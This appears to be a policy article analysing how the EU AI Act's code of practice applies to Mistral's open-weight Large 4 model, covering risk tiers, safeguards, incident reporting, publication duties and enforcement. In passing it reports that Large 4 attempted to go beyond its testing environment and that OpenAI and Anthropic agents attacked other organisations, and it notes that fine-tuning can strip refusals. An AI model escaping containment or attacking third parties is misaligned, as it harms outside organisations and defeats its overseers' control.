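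After the analysis, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four risks above, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for people getting around its safeguards.

Suppose Mistral set three tiers for cyber offence. At the lowest, a model helps people exploit known flaws. At the middle tier, it finds and exploits new flaws by itself, and at the highest, it carries out an entire break-in at a well-defended company. If Large 4 tested just below the highest tier, the safety margin could require Mistral to treat the model as having reached that tier. Mistral could then not release the model until it had the stronger safeguards its framework prescribed for that tier and had reassessed the risk.

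The company still writes its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. A developer could set the highest tier so high that it would never stop a release. But the developer has to justify its choices to the AI Office, so the value of this step depends heavily on how rigorously the office challenges them.

If a model on the market turns out to be too risky, the developer may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Mistral can't recall downloaded copies of Large 4, so it has to judge the risk correctly before it uploads the weights.

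### Safeguards, reports and incidents

The code doesn't ban open weights, but it requires safety measures to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer distributes the model. This is hard to meet with open weights because users can train away a model's refusals. A developer could remove dangerous material from the training data or offer its riskiest models only through an API.

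Samwald and colleagues also list staged access as an example of a safeguard, including a delay before the weights become available. The three weeks between Large 4's preview and its release were such a delay, though a delay doesn't protect anyone from problems that the testers miss.

The security rules are less strict for open-weight developers. Developers must protect their models from theft, including by a group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This duty ends once the developer publishes the weights. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one people can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. Mistral could have claimed this exemption for Large 4 even before the release, because Chinese open models score higher overall. The exemption is harder to justify for cyber skills, where Large 4 is unusually strong.

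The developer must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and which developments would undermine that judgement. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can check the developer's interpretation of the scores. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

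The developer must also update the report when a model's abilities change substantially. If Large 4 is in the upper tier, Mistral probably had to assess it again before releasing the weights, because the model had improved since the preview.

Finally, developers must track and report serious incidents. The deadline runs from the day the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

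| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI, for instance, found on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Under the five-day rule, its first report would have been due by 25 July, nearly two weeks after the attack began. The rule speeds up reporting only after a company notices an incident.

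This gap is wider for open weights, because Mistral can't see what people do with downloaded copies. The code tells developers to check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to help outsiders report incidents. Mistral could learn of a major attack that way, but it would probably miss one that drew little attention.

Developers also have to consider near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. Large 4's attempts to go beyond its testing environment may qualify. If so, they belong in an assessment of loss of control, even though software contained them.

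### How much the public gets to see

Most of this paperwork goes only to the AI Office:

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text within five business days of approval | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | Full text by the time of release, with limited exceptions | A summary, on the same condition |
| Reports of serious incidents | First report, updates and final report | Nothing required |
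| Detailed model architecture and test methods | On request | Nothing required |
| Summary of training content | Can ask for more information | Always required |

The condition on the summaries leaves a lot to judgement. A company can argue that nobody outside the company needs its framework to assess or reduce the risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive details from anything it publishes. It also doesn't have to publish a framework if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" than suitable reference models.

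Mistral would struggle to use that last exception for Large 4. A reference model must either have gone on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have been through the code's full risk assessment. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that add no real risk. Large 4 is probably well ahead of anything Mistral offered before July 2025, and a newer Chinese model counts only if its developer has done the full assessment and sent the AI Office a report.

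The lack of a public framework therefore has several possible explanations, and no public information rules out any of them. Mistral may have no model in the upper tier, in which case the code doesn't require a framework. It may have given one to the AI Office and concluded that it didn't need to publish a summary. It may also have a model in the upper tier but no framework, which would be a serious failure to follow the code.

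The rule on training content is stricter because it has no such condition. NVIDIA's page about Large 3 lists the model's training data as "Undisclosed". Mistral may still have complied, because the required summary could be among the documents on its legal site. But the summary has to include some information about the data, which is hard to reconcile with Mistral's policy of not discussing its training data.

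### Which deadline applies to which model?

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before then into compliance. The Commission's power to enforce the duties began a year after the duties themselves. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, qualifies for the later deadline, so its poor marks in Stanford's transparency index are not evidence that Mistral was already breaking the Act. Large 3 and Large 4 came out after the duties began, so the later deadline does not apply to them.

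The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a company's practices and asks for improvements. It held these talks throughout the first year. If they aren't enough, it can formally demand information, require access to a model for testing, order safety measures, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Independent evaluations can include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

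The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fixed amount is higher for companies with turnover below €500 million, so small developers can be fined a larger share of their turnover. A company with €200 million in turnover could pay up to €15 million, or 7.5%, while one with €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, or 3%. However, a company that has just raised €3 billion could afford a €15 million fine, and losing the right to offer its main model in Europe would harm it much more.

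Following the code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. A business that builds on Mistral's models can complain to the Commission if it thinks Mistral has broken the rules (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Employees can report problems to the AI Office through a secure whistleblower tool, which matters because much of the evidence is confidential.

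### Has Mistral received an information request?

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent two sets of formal requests. In one, it asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to developers that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions.

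Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not name the recipients. She said the Commission was already in close contact with some developers, so it had not sent the safety requests to all of them. Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received one.

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she counted about 10 requests on safety and about 20 on copyright. Euractiv had reported more than 30 on copyright alone, so even the totals are uncertain.

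It is not publicly known whether Mistral received a request. About ten developers got the safety questions, and Mistral could be one of them or one of those the Commission was already talking to. The Commission could send Mistral a request even if the company had done nothing wrong, or not send one even if it was dissatisfied with Mistral's practices. Companies that receive a request must answer it, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* warns that ignoring one or giving misleading information can lead to a fine.

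By mid-October the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other organisations, while lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The outcome matters for Mistral too, because it will help show how much control the office has over what companies do with their models before release.

Virkkunen partly shares Mensch's suspicion of his American rivals. She told journalists that warnings about human extinction could be marketing, but added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. She said the top priority was to develop European models faster, so that Europe would not depend on American and Chinese ones. The Commission, which supervises Mistral, would therefore set back one of its own goals if it restricted a leading European model, though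 this doesn't show that officials will be lenient.
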